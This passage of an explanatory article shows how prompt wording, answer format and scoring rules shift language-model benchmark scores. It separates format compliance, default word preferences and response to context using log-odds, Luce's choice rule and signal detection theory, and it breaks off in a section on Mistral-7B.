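# Why language-model test scores change with prompt format: compliance, default preferences and response to context

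## How a prompt, an answer format and a scoring rule produce a score

A language model is a computer program that continues text. To compare models, researchers and developers run them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and publish the share of questions each model gets right. That share depends on the model and the questions, but also on the wording of the prompt, the required answer format, and the rule for marking the output right or wrong.

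These details can reverse a ranking. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs that test models on the same questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question in 57 subjects. Meta's model LLaMA-65B scored 63.7% with one program and 48.8% with another. A rival model, Falcon-40B, scored 57.1% and 52.7%, so it ranked below LLaMA-65B with the first program and above it with the second.

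A gap like this can have three causes, which a single percentage does not distinguish. The model may not give its answer in the form the test requires. It may lean towards certain answers or words regardless of the question. Or it may respond, sensibly or not, to something in the prompt.

### Tokens and the two ways to read an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given a prompt, a model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The vocabulary often contains 100,000 tokens or more. To produce a sentence, a program repeatedly picks one token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. The program can pick the most probable token every time, or it can draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. With random draws, the same prompt can produce different texts.

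One MMLU question is about how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The correct option is A, protein transporters called GLUT4. The prompt contains the question, the four lettered options and the word "Answer:". Suppose the model gives the next token these invented probabilities: 0.40 for "The", 0.25 for "A", 0.12 for "C", 0.05 for "B", 0.03 for "D", and the rest for other tokens.

In log-probability scoring, the model doesn't write an answer. The scoring program compares the probabilities of the four letters, ignores all other tokens and takes the most probable letter as the answer. Here that is A, so the model gets the point. In text scoring, the model writes an answer and the tester scores the text. The most probable first token here is "The", so the output might be "The glucose enters through GLUT4 transporters." A rule that accepts only a letter at the start would give this zero. A person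 would give it the point, and so probably would an LLM judge, a language model used to decide whether a written answer is correct. The score can therefore change with the scoring rule even when the prompt and the probabilities stay the same. Hugging Face gives a similar example in which the model's most probable next token is "Zygote", a word outside the options. That model can earn full marks under log-probability scoring and zero under text scoring. To make such outputs rarer, testers often put a few solved examples before the question, which is called few-shot prompting.

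Testers can also rank whole answers instead of letters. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the calculation. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y* made of *m* tokens, the program adds up the log-probability of each token, given the prompt and the answer tokens before it:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

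The program picks the answer whose token log-probabilities have the highest sum. This tends to favour short answers, because every extra token adds a negative number. An answer of two tokens with probability 0.5 each sums to −1.39, while an answer of five tokens with probability 0.7 each sums to −1.78, so the program picks the shorter one. If it divides each sum by the number of tokens, it picks the longer one, with −0.36 against −0.69. Testers use both methods, and readers can't tell which one produced a score if the paper reports only "accuracy".

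Whether a model looks competent can depend on whether the test ranks answer letters or answer phrases. Biderman and colleagues ran GPT-NeoX-20B, an early open model, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. When they showed only the question and ranked the full text of each answer, the model scored 72.4%. When they listed the options with letters and ranked the letters, it scored 26.5%, about what guessing gives with four options. After looking at the model's completions on related tests, they attributed such results to a failure to follow the task and output format. This failure can't be detected from the score alone, because log-probability scoring always returns one of the listed answers.

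That guarantee is part of the method's appeal. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) lists its practical advantages: the tester needs no code to extract an answer, the model cannot reason at length before answering, and the method works on base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. But many companies do not expose their models' probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of higher-level mathematics, therefore ranks answers by probability for open-weight models and scores generated text for closed ones. Differences in score between the two groups may partly reflect the different scoring methods.

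### One item at three constraint levels

Tests also differ in their constraint level, which is how far they limit what the model may output. An invented item can illustrate this. It tests whether a model chooses the British word "lift" rather than the American "elevator" for a reader in London.

| Constraint level | Exact prompt | What the scorer looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Open generation: the model answers in its own words | "Write to a guest in London. The stairs in her building are closed. Tell her how to get to the sixth floor." | "lift" or "elevator" anywhere in the message |
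| Constrained generation: the model produces its own answer in a required form | "Fill the gap in this message to a guest in London. Reply with one word and nothing else. The stairs are closed, so please take the ___ to the sixth floor." | a single word |
| Forced choice: the model must pick a listed answer | "Which word fits the gap in this message to a guest in London? The stairs are closed, so please take the ___ to the sixth floor. A. elevator B. lift. Reply with A or B." | the letter A or B |

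In the second case, the tester can rely on the instruction or enforce the form by blocking all other tokens. In the third, the tester can read the letter the model writes or compare the probabilities of "A" and "B".

The three prompts test the same knowledge in different ways. A model can answer the first without using either word, for instance by telling the guest to ring the porter. The third includes both words, which may signal that the model has to choose between them. It also lists the options in order and labels them with letters, and a model can favour an option because of its position or label rather than its content. Researchers call this selection bias.

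### Compliance, base-rate preference and context effect

Compliance means that the output has the form the test asked for, whether or not the answer is correct. Suppose the model answers the one-word prompt with "Londoners would say lift." It has chosen the right word, but a scorer that accepts only a single word marks it wrong. A response is valid if the scoring rule can extract an answer from it, so this one is invalid under the single-word rule but would be valid under a more lenient rule that searched for "lift."

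Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, put the same questions from seven benchmarks into five prompt templates. One template required a bare JSON object, a standard format for passing data between programs, and forbade any other markup. With this template, Microsoft's Phi-4 began 85.3% of its outputs with a code fence, the marks that separate a block of code from the surrounding text. The scorer could extract an answer from only 2.8% of the outputs, and accuracy was 0.7%. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst templates was 76 percentage points for Phi-4 and 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B, a larger model from Alibaba. Mehta also cut every output off at 24 tokens, which left little room for the reasoning that one template requested, so the limit may have caused some of the invalid responses. Either way, the 0.7% accuracy is very little evidence of what Phi-4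 knows.

A base-rate preference, or default, is the model's tendency towards an answer, label or word before the question or context has any effect. A tester can check for one on the one-word item by deleting "in London". Suppose the model then writes "elevator" in 95 runs out of 100, and still writes it in 60 when "in London" is restored. Restoring the phrase raises "lift" from 5 runs to 40, so the model does respond to the context, but the default is strong enough that most runs are still wrong for a London reader.

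A context effect is the change in the answer when the context changes and the answer format stays fixed. In the example, it is 35 points in the right direction. Context sensitivity, the size of such effects, is desirable when the context is relevant and a defect when it is not. It would be a defect, for instance, if the model switched to "lift" because a guest in Chicago had booked a room called the London Suite. A single switch is weak evidence of a context effect, because random sampling of tokens can also change the answer. When Mehta repeated each prompt five times, 42.3% of the repeated sets contained more than one distinct answer.

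Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, measured both default and context effect on this very contrast between American and British English. They had ten models answer general-knowledge questions in about 50 words, first in "English" and then in "British English", and classified each answer as American or British with a method that was right 93% of the time on news passages. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave American answers 79% of the time by default and 45% when the prompt asked for British English. StableLM-2-1.6B, a small model from a British company, went from 74% to 70%. The two defaults are close together, but one model moved by 34 points and the other by 4. A tester who had only the second set of figures could not tell a weak response to the request from a strong default. (An explicit request is also a much broader hint than a reader's address, so these figures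 do not predict how GPT-4o would do on the London item.)

The default also appears in the probabilities. Nayeem and Rafiei gave ten versions of open models pairs of sentences that had the same number of tokens and differed only in using the American or British form. On average, all ten assigned the British version a lower probability. Log-probability scoring therefore removes the problem of invalid responses but leaves the preference for American words in the score. A tester can write the three sources as separate terms of one probability, but a benchmark score shows only their combined result.

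### How far formatting alone can move a score

The best-known measurement of the problem is from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a grammar that generates prompt formats differing only in ways no reader would take to alter the meaning, such as a colon or a dash after "Answer", capitals or lower case, a space or a line break between fields, and letters or Roman numerals for the options. They applied it to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the solved examples in the prompt fixed. Their search method, FormatSpread, looks for the best and worst formats without running every format on every question. The spread is the difference in accuracy between the two.

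Across 320 formats per task, the median spread was 17 percentage points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6 for GPT-3.5. The largest spread on any task was 88 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 56 for GPT-3.5. The two models' results are not strictly comparable because Sclar and colleagues scored them differently. For LLaMA, they ranked the valid answers by probability. They could not get GPT-3.5's full probabilities, so they checked whether its text began with the right answer. They also found that when one format beat another on one model, it did so on a second model only 56 to 61% of the time, depending on the pair of models, compared with 50% by chance.

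One example from Sclar and colleagues shows why such a spread is hard to interpret. The task is to sort a short passage about a stereotype into one of four types (gender, profession, race or religion). Under probability ranking, a format with colons after "passage" and "answer" scored 4.3%, and the same format without the colons scored 82.6%. Ranking always returns a valid answer, so invalid responses cannot explain the 4.3%, which is far below the 25% expected from guessing. A model would score about that low if the colons triggered a base-rate preference that made it give one rare label to nearly every passage, but Sclar and colleagues did not test that explanation. Under text scoring, the format with colons scored higher, at 61.2% compared with 33.2% without them, so the effect of the colons seems to have depended on how the tester read the answer.

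Compliance also affected scores. Under text scoring, accuracy in four smaller models rose and fell with the share of outputs that matched any valid option, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.96. Some correlation is expected because every correct answer is also a valid one, but the highest correlations, for the Falcon models, suggest that when these models missed the right answer, they often gave no valid answer.

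Some of the newer models that have replaced LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5 hardly react to such changes. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave eight models questions from the US law school admission test with no added instructions, with an expert persona and with a constrained format. The frontier models scored between 97% and 99% throughout, which left little room for improvement, but even the small models showed no significant difference over 1,037 questions. Three prompts are a much weaker test than 320 formats, though, and researchers still disagree about what causes the larger spreads. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute much of the reported sensitivity to the scoring rules, whereas Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, find that the prompt template typically influences a model's raw next-token scores more than the question does.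 When a score changes with the format in a particular test, neither finding establishes whether compliance, the base-rate preference or the response to context changed.

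## Separating compliance, default preference and context effect in theory

A tester places one test item with two competing words, *a* and *b*, in two kinds of context, one where *a* is right and one where *b* is right. In the lift example, *a* is "elevator", *b* is "lift", and the contexts are messages to guests in Chicago and in London. The tester runs the item many times in each context and counts the outputs that are *a*, *b* or invalid. If a few assumptions hold, the tester can calculate from these counts how much each of the three causes contributes to the score.

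### Three quantities behind one score

Let *v* be the share of responses that are valid. For the valid ones, the arithmetic is simplest in log-odds. If a model picks *a* with probability *p* and *b* otherwise, the log-odds of *a* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). They are zero when the model picks both words equally often, positive when it favours *a* and negative when it favours *b*. The logistic function turns log-odds back into a probability:

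$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Log-odds of 1 correspond to a probability of 0.73, and log-odds of 3 to 0.95.

Now suppose that the model has a base-rate preference of size β for *a*, and that each context pushes the log-odds by γ towards the word it favours. Write *L*<sub>a</sub> for the log-odds of *a* in contexts favouring *a*, and *L*<sub>b</sub> for the log-odds of *a* in contexts favouring *b*:

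$$L_a = \beta + \gamma, \qquad L_b = \beta - \gamma$$

Adding the two equations removes γ, and subtracting them removes β:

$$\beta = \frac{L_a + L_b}{2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{L_a - L_b}{2}$$

In the earlier example, the model wrote "elevator" in 60 of 100 runs for a guest in London. Suppose it also writes "elevator" in 98 of 100 runs for a guest in Chicago. The log-odds are 0.41 and 3.89, so the default preference (β = 2.15) is larger than the context effect (γ = 1.74).

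β is a midpoint between two contexts. It equals the model's default without any context only if the two contexts push equally hard, and in this example they don't. With no city in the prompt, the model wrote "elevator" in 95 of 100 runs, which gives log-odds of 2.94. From there, London moves the log-odds by 2.54 and Chicago by only 0.95. It is therefore worth running the item without context as well. (Domain-conditional PMI, which scores an answer by how much the question raises its probability, relies on a baseline of this kind, and the persuasion score, like γ, measures how far a context moves a model's answers.)

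The score follows from the same quantities. In contexts favouring *a*, a valid response is right with probability σ(β+γ). In contexts favouring *b*, it is right when the model picks *b*, which has probability 1 − σ(β−γ), or σ(γ−β). If the test set has equal numbers of both contexts and invalid responses count as wrong, the score is

$$\text{score} = v \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(\gamma+\beta) + \sigma(\gamma-\beta)\right]$$

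On a balanced set, accuracy doesn't depend on which word the default favours, because changing the sign of β only swaps the two terms. A very strong default pushes accuracy among valid responses towards 50%, since the model gets nearly all of one half right and nearly all of the other half wrong. It can't push accuracy below 50%, so if a model does worse than that on a balanced two-word set, γ must be negative, which means the contexts move the model towards the wrong word.

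### Three models that all score 0.60

The formula has three unknowns and one output, so very different models can get the same score. The last two columns of this table give the score each model would get if every item favoured the same word.

| Model's main fault | *v* | β | γ | Balanced set | Every item favours *a* | Every item favours *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often invalid | 0.632 | 0 | 2.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
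| Strong default | 1 | 3 | 1.67 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Weak context effect | 1 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The often-invalid model picks the right word in 95% of its valid responses, since σ(2.94) is 0.95, but only 63.2% of its responses are valid, so its score is 0.632 × 0.95 = 0.60. A more lenient scoring rule would recover most of the score lost to invalid responses. Dividing the score by *v*, the share of valid responses, also recovers the 0.95, but this correction is accurate only if the invalid responses are a random sample.

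For the model with the strong default, the two terms are σ(4.67) = 0.99 and σ(−1.33) = 0.21, which average 0.60. If a tester could remove only the default, the score would rise to σ(1.67) = 0.84. No similar fix would help the model with the weak context effect, because its outputs are already all valid and it has no default to remove.

The mix of items in the test set affects only the model with the strong default. That model would score 0.83 if 80% of the items favoured *a*, and 0.37 if 20% did. A test of British usage written by Americans, with most items favouring the American word, would rank this model well above the other two.

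Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a real pair of this sort in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*. On When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a model recognises when a request warrants calling an external tool, Google's gemma-2-9b and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. The Google model rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while the Microsoft model called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. An engineer who saw only the accuracies would have no reason to treat the models differently, but the Google model needs to call the tool more often and the Microsoft model less often.

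### What changing the constraint level adds

A tester can estimate *v*, β and γ within a single format. Running the same item at a second constraint level shows whether the format only filters outputs or also changes the model's preferences.

Suppose that in open generation a model uses *a* in 30% of its outputs, *b* in 10%, and neither word in the remaining 60%. If forced choice does nothing except remove the other outputs, the 3-to-1 ratio of *a* to *b* should survive:

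$$P(a) = \frac{0.30}{0.30+0.10} = 0.75, \qquad P(b) = \frac{0.10}{0.30+0.10} = 0.25$$

The prediction comes from a principle that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 for human choices. Each option *i* has a fixed positive strength *s*<sub>i</sub>, and the probability of choosing it from a set *S* is its share of the total strength in that set:

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in S} s_j}$$

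The ratio of two probabilities is then *s*<sub>a</sub>/*s*<sub>b</sub>, whatever else is in the set. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. When each word is a single token and the tester blocks all other tokens without changing the prompt, the ratio necessarily stays the same, because the program only rescales the remaining probabilities.

Suppose forced choice instead gives 50% and 50%. The log-odds of *a* have dropped from 1.10 to 0, so the format has changed the preference itself. Comparing the formats in both kinds of context shows which quantity changed. Say the open log-odds are 2 in contexts favouring *a* and 0 in contexts favouring *b*, so β and γ are both 1. If forced choice raises them to 3 and 1, β has risen to 2 and γ is still 1, so listing the words strengthened the default preference. If forced choice gives 3 and −1, β is still 1 and γ has risen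 to 2, so the model now responds more strongly to the context.

Both runs need the same sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. For single-token words, a temperature of *T* divides the log-odds, and therefore both β and γ, by *T*. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always writes the most likely word, so a 3-to-1 preference looks the same as a 300-to-1 preference.

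### Why naming both words can change their odds

In the lift example, only the forced-choice prompt contains the words "lift" and "elevator". Since each new token depends on everything before it, listing the words changes the context as well as the format. Seeing both words may show the model that the item is about British and American usage, which would raise γ. Listing also presents the words as equal options, even though the model often produces one unprompted and seldom produces the other. If the model must reply with a letter, the program compares the probabilities of "A" and "B" instead of the words, which introduces selection bias.

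Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, measured how much adding a label to a list changes a model's preference between two labels already on it. The task was to classify short texts, such as requests from bank customers. For each text, they recorded the log-odds between the right label and its strongest rival before and after adding one more label. When Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, had all the options in its prompt, the extra label typically shifted the log-odds by 0.70 to 1.10. A shift of 1 turns an even choice into 73 to 27. For Kev-4B, a model that scores each option separately without the full list as input, the shift was only 0.01 to 0.03.

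Those two models differ in more than the list, but Rajput and colleagues also tested a single commercial model, Jev, in both ways. When Jev chose from a list, adding one option typically shifted its log-odds by 0.20 to 0.52, more than the 0.15 to 0.17 that repeated runs of the same comparison produced by chance. Even an off-topic label that received at most 0.1% of the probability had this effect. When Jev instead answered a separate yes/no question about each option, the shift was below 0.02. However, choosing the option with the highest "yes" probability gave the right label 8.7 percentage points less often than choosing from the list. Measuring a preference that doesn't depend on the list may therefore require a format in which the model performs worse.

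Other work finds the same instability. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates it with a survey question about the importance of family. With "not at all important" on the list, a model might give "very important" 84% and "not very important" 7%. Removing the barely used option changes these figures to 75% and 15%, so their ratio falls from 12 to 5, when both should have risen slightly and in proportion. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested models against six axioms of rational choice. The axiom that other options should not affect this ratio held least well across the models. Adding an option that was plainly worse than another shifted the log-odds of the original pair. But models differed widely on an index of how well they kept to the axiom. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.920 and Gemma 4 scored 0.122, so one model's result is a poor guide to another's.

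*Prism-1* (2026) points out that two existing methods make a model's answer independent of the order of the options but still read it from tokens computed with every option present, so the ratios can change when the list contains different options.

These studies all change an existing list. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tests whether models adopt other participants' answers, but it also provides data on the move from a model's own words to a list. As a first step, six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google filled the gap in each of ten sentences 100 times with one word of their own. Each model then chose from four listed words in random order. Thirty-six of these lists included both the model's most frequent word and another word it had written at least 5% of the time. If the list had only removed other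 outputs, the model should have chosen its most frequent word almost every time, but it chose another word in 16 of the 36 lists.

Some reversals were extreme. One sentence says that a boy feels "a deep sense of ____" in his first weeks at a new school. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol filled the blank with "isolation" more often than with any other word, but when the list also contained "alienation", it chose "isolation" in none of the 100 trials. GPT-6 Luna most often described the supports of an old bridge as "weakened" and never as "compromised", but when offered both words, it chose "weakened" only 14% of the time. Sampling error could reverse pairs that were nearly tied in the first step, but it cannot plausibly explain results like these. A fixed preference for one position cannot explain them either, because the order was random. But the wording of the instruction also changed between the steps,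 so the data do not show how much of the effect came from the list alone.

The ratio can also change when people's preferences stay the same. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives the example of a population in which half the people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. When the options are "dog" and "cat", they split evenly. When "feline" is added, the dog lovers still choose "dog", but the cat lovers split evenly between the synonyms "cat" and "feline". The ratio of "dog" to "cat" rises from 1 to 2, whereas Luce's rule would give each word a third of the choices.

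The same thing can happen in the example with 30%, 10% and 60%. If the other outputs all meant the same as *b*, a model forced to choose between *a* and *b* might reasonably give *b* in those cases, which would produce 30% and 70%. A tester should therefore read the "other" outputs before concluding that the list changed the preference. Jev behaved partly in this way when Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the strongest wrong label. The right label's probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas Luce's rule predicted a fall to about 49%. But the paraphrase and the original wrong label did not split their combined probability equally. The paraphrase received only about a third, so the model did not treat the two wordings as interchangeable.

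### The same split in signal detection theory

Psychologists face a similar problem with human observers. Someone who says "yes, I heard a tone" on most trials may have good hearing or may just tend to say "yes". Signal detection theory separates these possibilities with two measures. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is how well the observer tells a tone from no tone, and the criterion, *c*, is how much evidence the observer needs before saying "yes".

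To apply this to the two-word item, treat *a* as the "yes" answer. Let *H* be the share of *a* in contexts favouring *a* (the hits) and *F* the share of *a* in contexts favouring *b* (the false alarms). Dong and colleagues give the standard formulas:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

Here *z* is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations. If we use log-odds instead of *z*, sensitivity becomes *L*<sub>a</sub> − *L*<sub>b</sub>, which equals 2γ, and the criterion becomes −½(*L*<sub>a</sub> + *L*<sub>b</sub>), which equals −β. A higher β therefore means a lower criterion, so a model with a strong default for *a* will answer *a* on little evidence.

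With the ordinary *z* formulas, the model with the strong default has a hit rate of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.79, which gives a *d*′ of 1.54 and a *c* of −1.58. The model with the weak context effect has a *d*′ of 0.51 and a *c* of 0. The two models have equal scores, although the first is about three times as sensitive to context, as measured by *d*′.

Dong and colleagues go beyond two kinds of context and grade the evidence. Their 1,880 questions each describe a physical situation and a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and ask whether using the tool is wise. A fixed rule computes how much the tool helps or harms, from −3 to +3. They then fit the model's probability of answering "Yes" to that evidence, *u*:

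$$P(\text{Yes} \mid u) = \sigma\left(k(u - \tau)\right)$$

The slope *k* is the sensitivity, and τ is the level of evidence at which the fitted curve reaches 50%. For two questions with evidence +*u* and −*u*, half the difference between the log-odds is γ = *ku*, and half their sum is the default, β = −*k*τ. Since τ = −β/*k*, a model's τ can move towards zero just because the model gets better at telling the cases apart. Dong and colleagues attribute part of the drift they saw in larger models to this effect.

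They also show that a default can combine caution about acting with a preference for the word "No", either of which may make a model say "No" too often. To separate the two, they also asked the questions in reversed wordings, such as whether using the tool is a mistake, so that "No" meant "act". Caution moves the criterion in the same direction in both versions, while a preference for the word moves it in opposite directions. Half the sum of the two criteria therefore measures caution, and half the difference measures the word preference. The same method separates β and γ. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, most of the apparent caution was a preference for "No". The other twelve remained cautious once they had removed that preference.

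### Whether the two quantities move independently

The split is most useful if β and γ can change separately. If every intervention that shifts the default also changes the context effect, a tester can still calculate both numbers but can't treat them as separate causes.

Laubrock (2026) tested this directly in *Represented but misread*. Six open base models and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and he compared the log-probabilities of the two answers. One version of the prompt stated that about 20% of the texts in the study came from an AI, and another stated 80%. This percentage gives no information about any particular text, so changing it should shift the criterion by the same amount for every text and leave sensitivity unchanged.

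Raising the stated share moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards "AI". In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text at either share, so the measured criterion could not move. The mean shift over all 72 was 1.19. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, but the change was statistically reliable in 28 of the 72. Laubrock also looked separately at the 14 comparisons in which the answers varied enough under both statements, and found that the criterion shifted reliably in all 14 and sensitivity in 3.

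The separation held well but not perfectly. A change of 0.14 is small compared with 1.19, but not compared with some effects researchers want to measure, such as the average reduction of 0.34 in sensitivity that post-training caused in Laubrock's study. He therefore averaged over both orders of the answer options and compared model versions only on identical prompts, which seems a sensible minimum.

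He also used an ideal observer as a benchmark for how far the criterion should move. An observer who took the stated share at face value would shift the log-odds of every text by ln 16, or 2.77. The shift was 0.18 to 1.40 in the base models and 3.67 to 10.93 in five of the six post-trained models. These amounts depended a good deal on the wording. In the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, the shift was 10.65 when the sentence named the share of AI texts first and 5.61 when it named the human share first.

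*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a less favourable result. Cacioli expected temperature to affect only the criterion. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters answered factual questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in all. In this study, sensitivity means how well a model's confidence in its answer, measured by the answer's average log-probability per token, separates its right answers from its wrong ones. This sensitivity is not the same quantity as γ, but the question of independence is the same.

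Raising the temperature from the lowest setting to the highest steadily shifted the criterion and also increased measured sensitivity. The area under the curve, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose by 0.07 to 0.15. Accuracy fell, in one case from 59.2% to 33.6%, so the models had not become more knowledgeable. Cacioli attributes the result to temperature changing which answer the model writes, whereas a human listener hears the same tone however willing they are to say "yes". The two-word model also gives reason to expect temperature to affect both measures, because temperature rescales β and γ together.

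Cacioli also prompted the models to be more cautious. The criterion barely moved, but two of the models began refusing to answer about a tenth of the questions, and sensitivity fell by 0.11 to 0.25. An instruction that should have changed only the default also changed the share of valid responses and the sensitivity.

Dong and colleagues came closest to moving the criterion alone. They added a fixed direction to a model's internal activations that made it more likely to say "Yes", then trained an ordinary copy of the model to imitate the result. This shifted the criterion towards acting clearly in three of the four models, and just short of their threshold in the fourth. No model's sensitivity changed significantly, but for two of the four the data were too noisy to rule out a meaningful change. Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity in all four models and also moved the criterion.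 Together, the three studies support treating default and context effect as separate quantities, but a tester has to check that each intervention moved only one of them.

### Where the separation fails

The formulas for β and γ use only valid responses, so they give wrong estimates if some answers are more likely than others to be invalid. Suppose a model replies with the bare word when it picks "elevator" but tends to explain itself when it picks "lift", as in "Londoners would say lift." If 90% of its "elevator" answers and 30% of its "lift" answers pass a single-word rule in both contexts, the log-odds of "elevator" among valid responses are too high by ln(0.90/0.30), or 1.10, in each. The whole error goes into β, so a difference in how the model phrases its answers looks like a default preference for American words.

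If validity depends on whether the answer is right, the error affects γ instead. Suppose the right answers of the model with the weak context effect are valid twice as often as its wrong ones. This adds ln 2, or 0.69, to its γ of 0.41 and raises accuracy among valid responses from 0.60 to 0.75. Dividing the score by *v* would give the same inflated 0.75.

The scoring rule can cause the same distortion. When Cacioli had a human check a sample of the automatic scoring, the program had missed 30.1% of matches with the correct answer, often because the model was verbose. He argues that comparisons between temperatures are still valid because each question produces the same verbose answer at every temperature. This argument is not fully convincing, because he also explains his main result by saying that temperature changes what the model writes. Log-probability scoring hides the problem when the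 model gives both answer words almost no probability. For this reason, Laubrock excluded conditions from his statistical comparisons if the two answers together had less than 30% of the probability.

Averaging over items can also hide a default. Suppose γ is 1.67 throughout a test, and β is 3 for half the items and −3 for the other half. If the tester pools all the counts before estimating β and γ, the share of *a* is 0.60 in contexts favouring *a* and 0.40 in contexts favouring *b*. This gives a β of 0 and a γ of 0.41, the same values as for the model with the weak context effect. Estimating β and γ for each item before averaging avoids this problem, but requires either many samples per item or access to the model's probabilities.

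Finally, β and γ may differ between formats, in which case a value from one format doesn't carry over to another. The ratio tests show that they differ when the tester adds a list, but they also differ between formats at a single constraint level. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, had four models make 4,442 kinds of arbitrary choice in open generation, first with a direct request and then in 30 everyday scenarios. One model said 42 in 73% of runs when asked for a random number, but in 13% when asked to pick a number for a raffle ticket or some similar purpose. Only about a quarter of the strong defaults survived such rewording. Blumer, Kumar and Kleinberg (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, likewise found that seemingly unimportant changes in how they asked for a preference could radically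 alter which of two numbers, baby names or invented cities a model preferred.

A ratio test therefore needs a control. If β changes by 1 between open generation and forced choice, the tester should also reword the open prompt without adding a list, because rewording alone might change β by 1. If β and γ differ between the formats, a formula that combines *v* from open generation with β and γ from forced choice describes neither test.

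## Scoring the same answers in different ways

A tester can isolate compliance by scoring the same model outputs under different rules. The model's default preferences and its response to the context don't vary between rules, so any change in score comes from the rule, as in the earlier example of "Londoners would say lift."

This works only if every rule scores the same text. Comparing written answers with log-probability scoring does not meet this condition, so the default preference can also differ between the two scores.

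### Correcting a score for invalid answers

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, set out the quantities a tester needs. The format-following rate is *v*, the share of valid responses. The observed score, *S*, counts every other output as wrong. The true score, *T*, is what a perfect reader would award regardless of form. If another program has to use the output, *S* is the relevant score, because an answer the program can't read is useless to it. If the test is about knowledge, the tester wants *T*, which usually requires human readers or a good judge. Do and colleagues therefore estimate it:

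$$\hat{T} = \frac{S}{v}$$

This estimate is the accuracy among the answers that follow the requested format. For example, ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) was given questions from MMLU and asked to reply with either an option's letter or its text.

| | Reply with the letter | Reply with the option's text |
|---|---|---|
| Format-following rate *v* | 96.6% | 23.2% |
| Observed score *S* | 66.2% | 12.7% |
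| Estimate *S*/*v* | 68.6% | 54.9% |
| Lowest possible true score | 66.2% | 12.7% |
| Highest possible true score | 69.6% | 89.5% |

The observed scores differ by 53.5 points and the estimates by only 13.7, so most of the gap seems to come from compliance. But the estimate depends on an assumption about the answers that the rule rejected. Write *A*<sub>valid</sub> for the accuracy of the valid answers and *A*<sub>invalid</sub> for the accuracy that a perfect reader would find among the invalid ones. Then

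$$T = v A_{\text{valid}} + (1-v) A_{\text{invalid}}, \qquad \hat{T} - T = (1-v)(A_{\text{valid}} - A_{\text{invalid}})$$

The estimate is exact only if invalid answers are right as often as valid ones, or if there are no invalid answers. Without that assumption, the invalid answers could all be wrong or all be right, which gives the bounds in the last two rows of the table:

$$S \le T \le S + (1 - v)$$

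The bounds are 3.4 points apart for letters and 76.8 points apart for option text. The range for option text contains the whole range for letters, so these data can't show whether replying with option text made ChatGPT more or less accurate.

Do and colleagues do give a test of when the estimate is reliable, and the 54.9% passes it. The test requires

$$v \ge \frac{1}{1 + n\left(\frac{\epsilon}{t s}\right)^2}$$

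where *n* is the number of questions, ε the acceptable error (they use 5 points), *s* the standard deviation of the scores of the valid answers, and *t* a constant close to 2. If about half the valid answers are right, the test demands a format-following rate of about 66% with 200 questions, but only 7% with 5,000. It treats the valid answers as a random sample of all the answers, so it covers sampling error and nothing else. More questions do nothing to bring the bounds together.

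Further assumptions can narrow the bounds. If invalid answers are no more accurate than valid ones, the true score for option text is at most 54.9%. If invalid answers are at least as accurate as guessing among four options, the true score is at least 31.9%, but this second assumption fails when the model refused to answer or ran out of space.

A tester can also try to make more outputs valid. Do and colleagues tried this with seven ways of marking the final answer, such as bold type or double brackets. Five solved examples in the prompt raised ChatGPT's average format-following rate on MMLU from 73.0% to 85.3%. Training it on 6,500 formatted examples raised the rate to 99.6%, and the standard deviation of the estimates across the seven formats fell from 15.3 points to 0.8. But both methods produce new answers, so they can also change the model's preferences or knowledge.

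### Mistral-7B's 4.22%

The estimate can fail badly. In 2024, Do and colleagues reported that Mistral-7B, a small model that newer ones have since replaced, scored 58.69% when it answered by letter and 4.22% when it answered by option text. They interpreted this as a strong bias towards letters.

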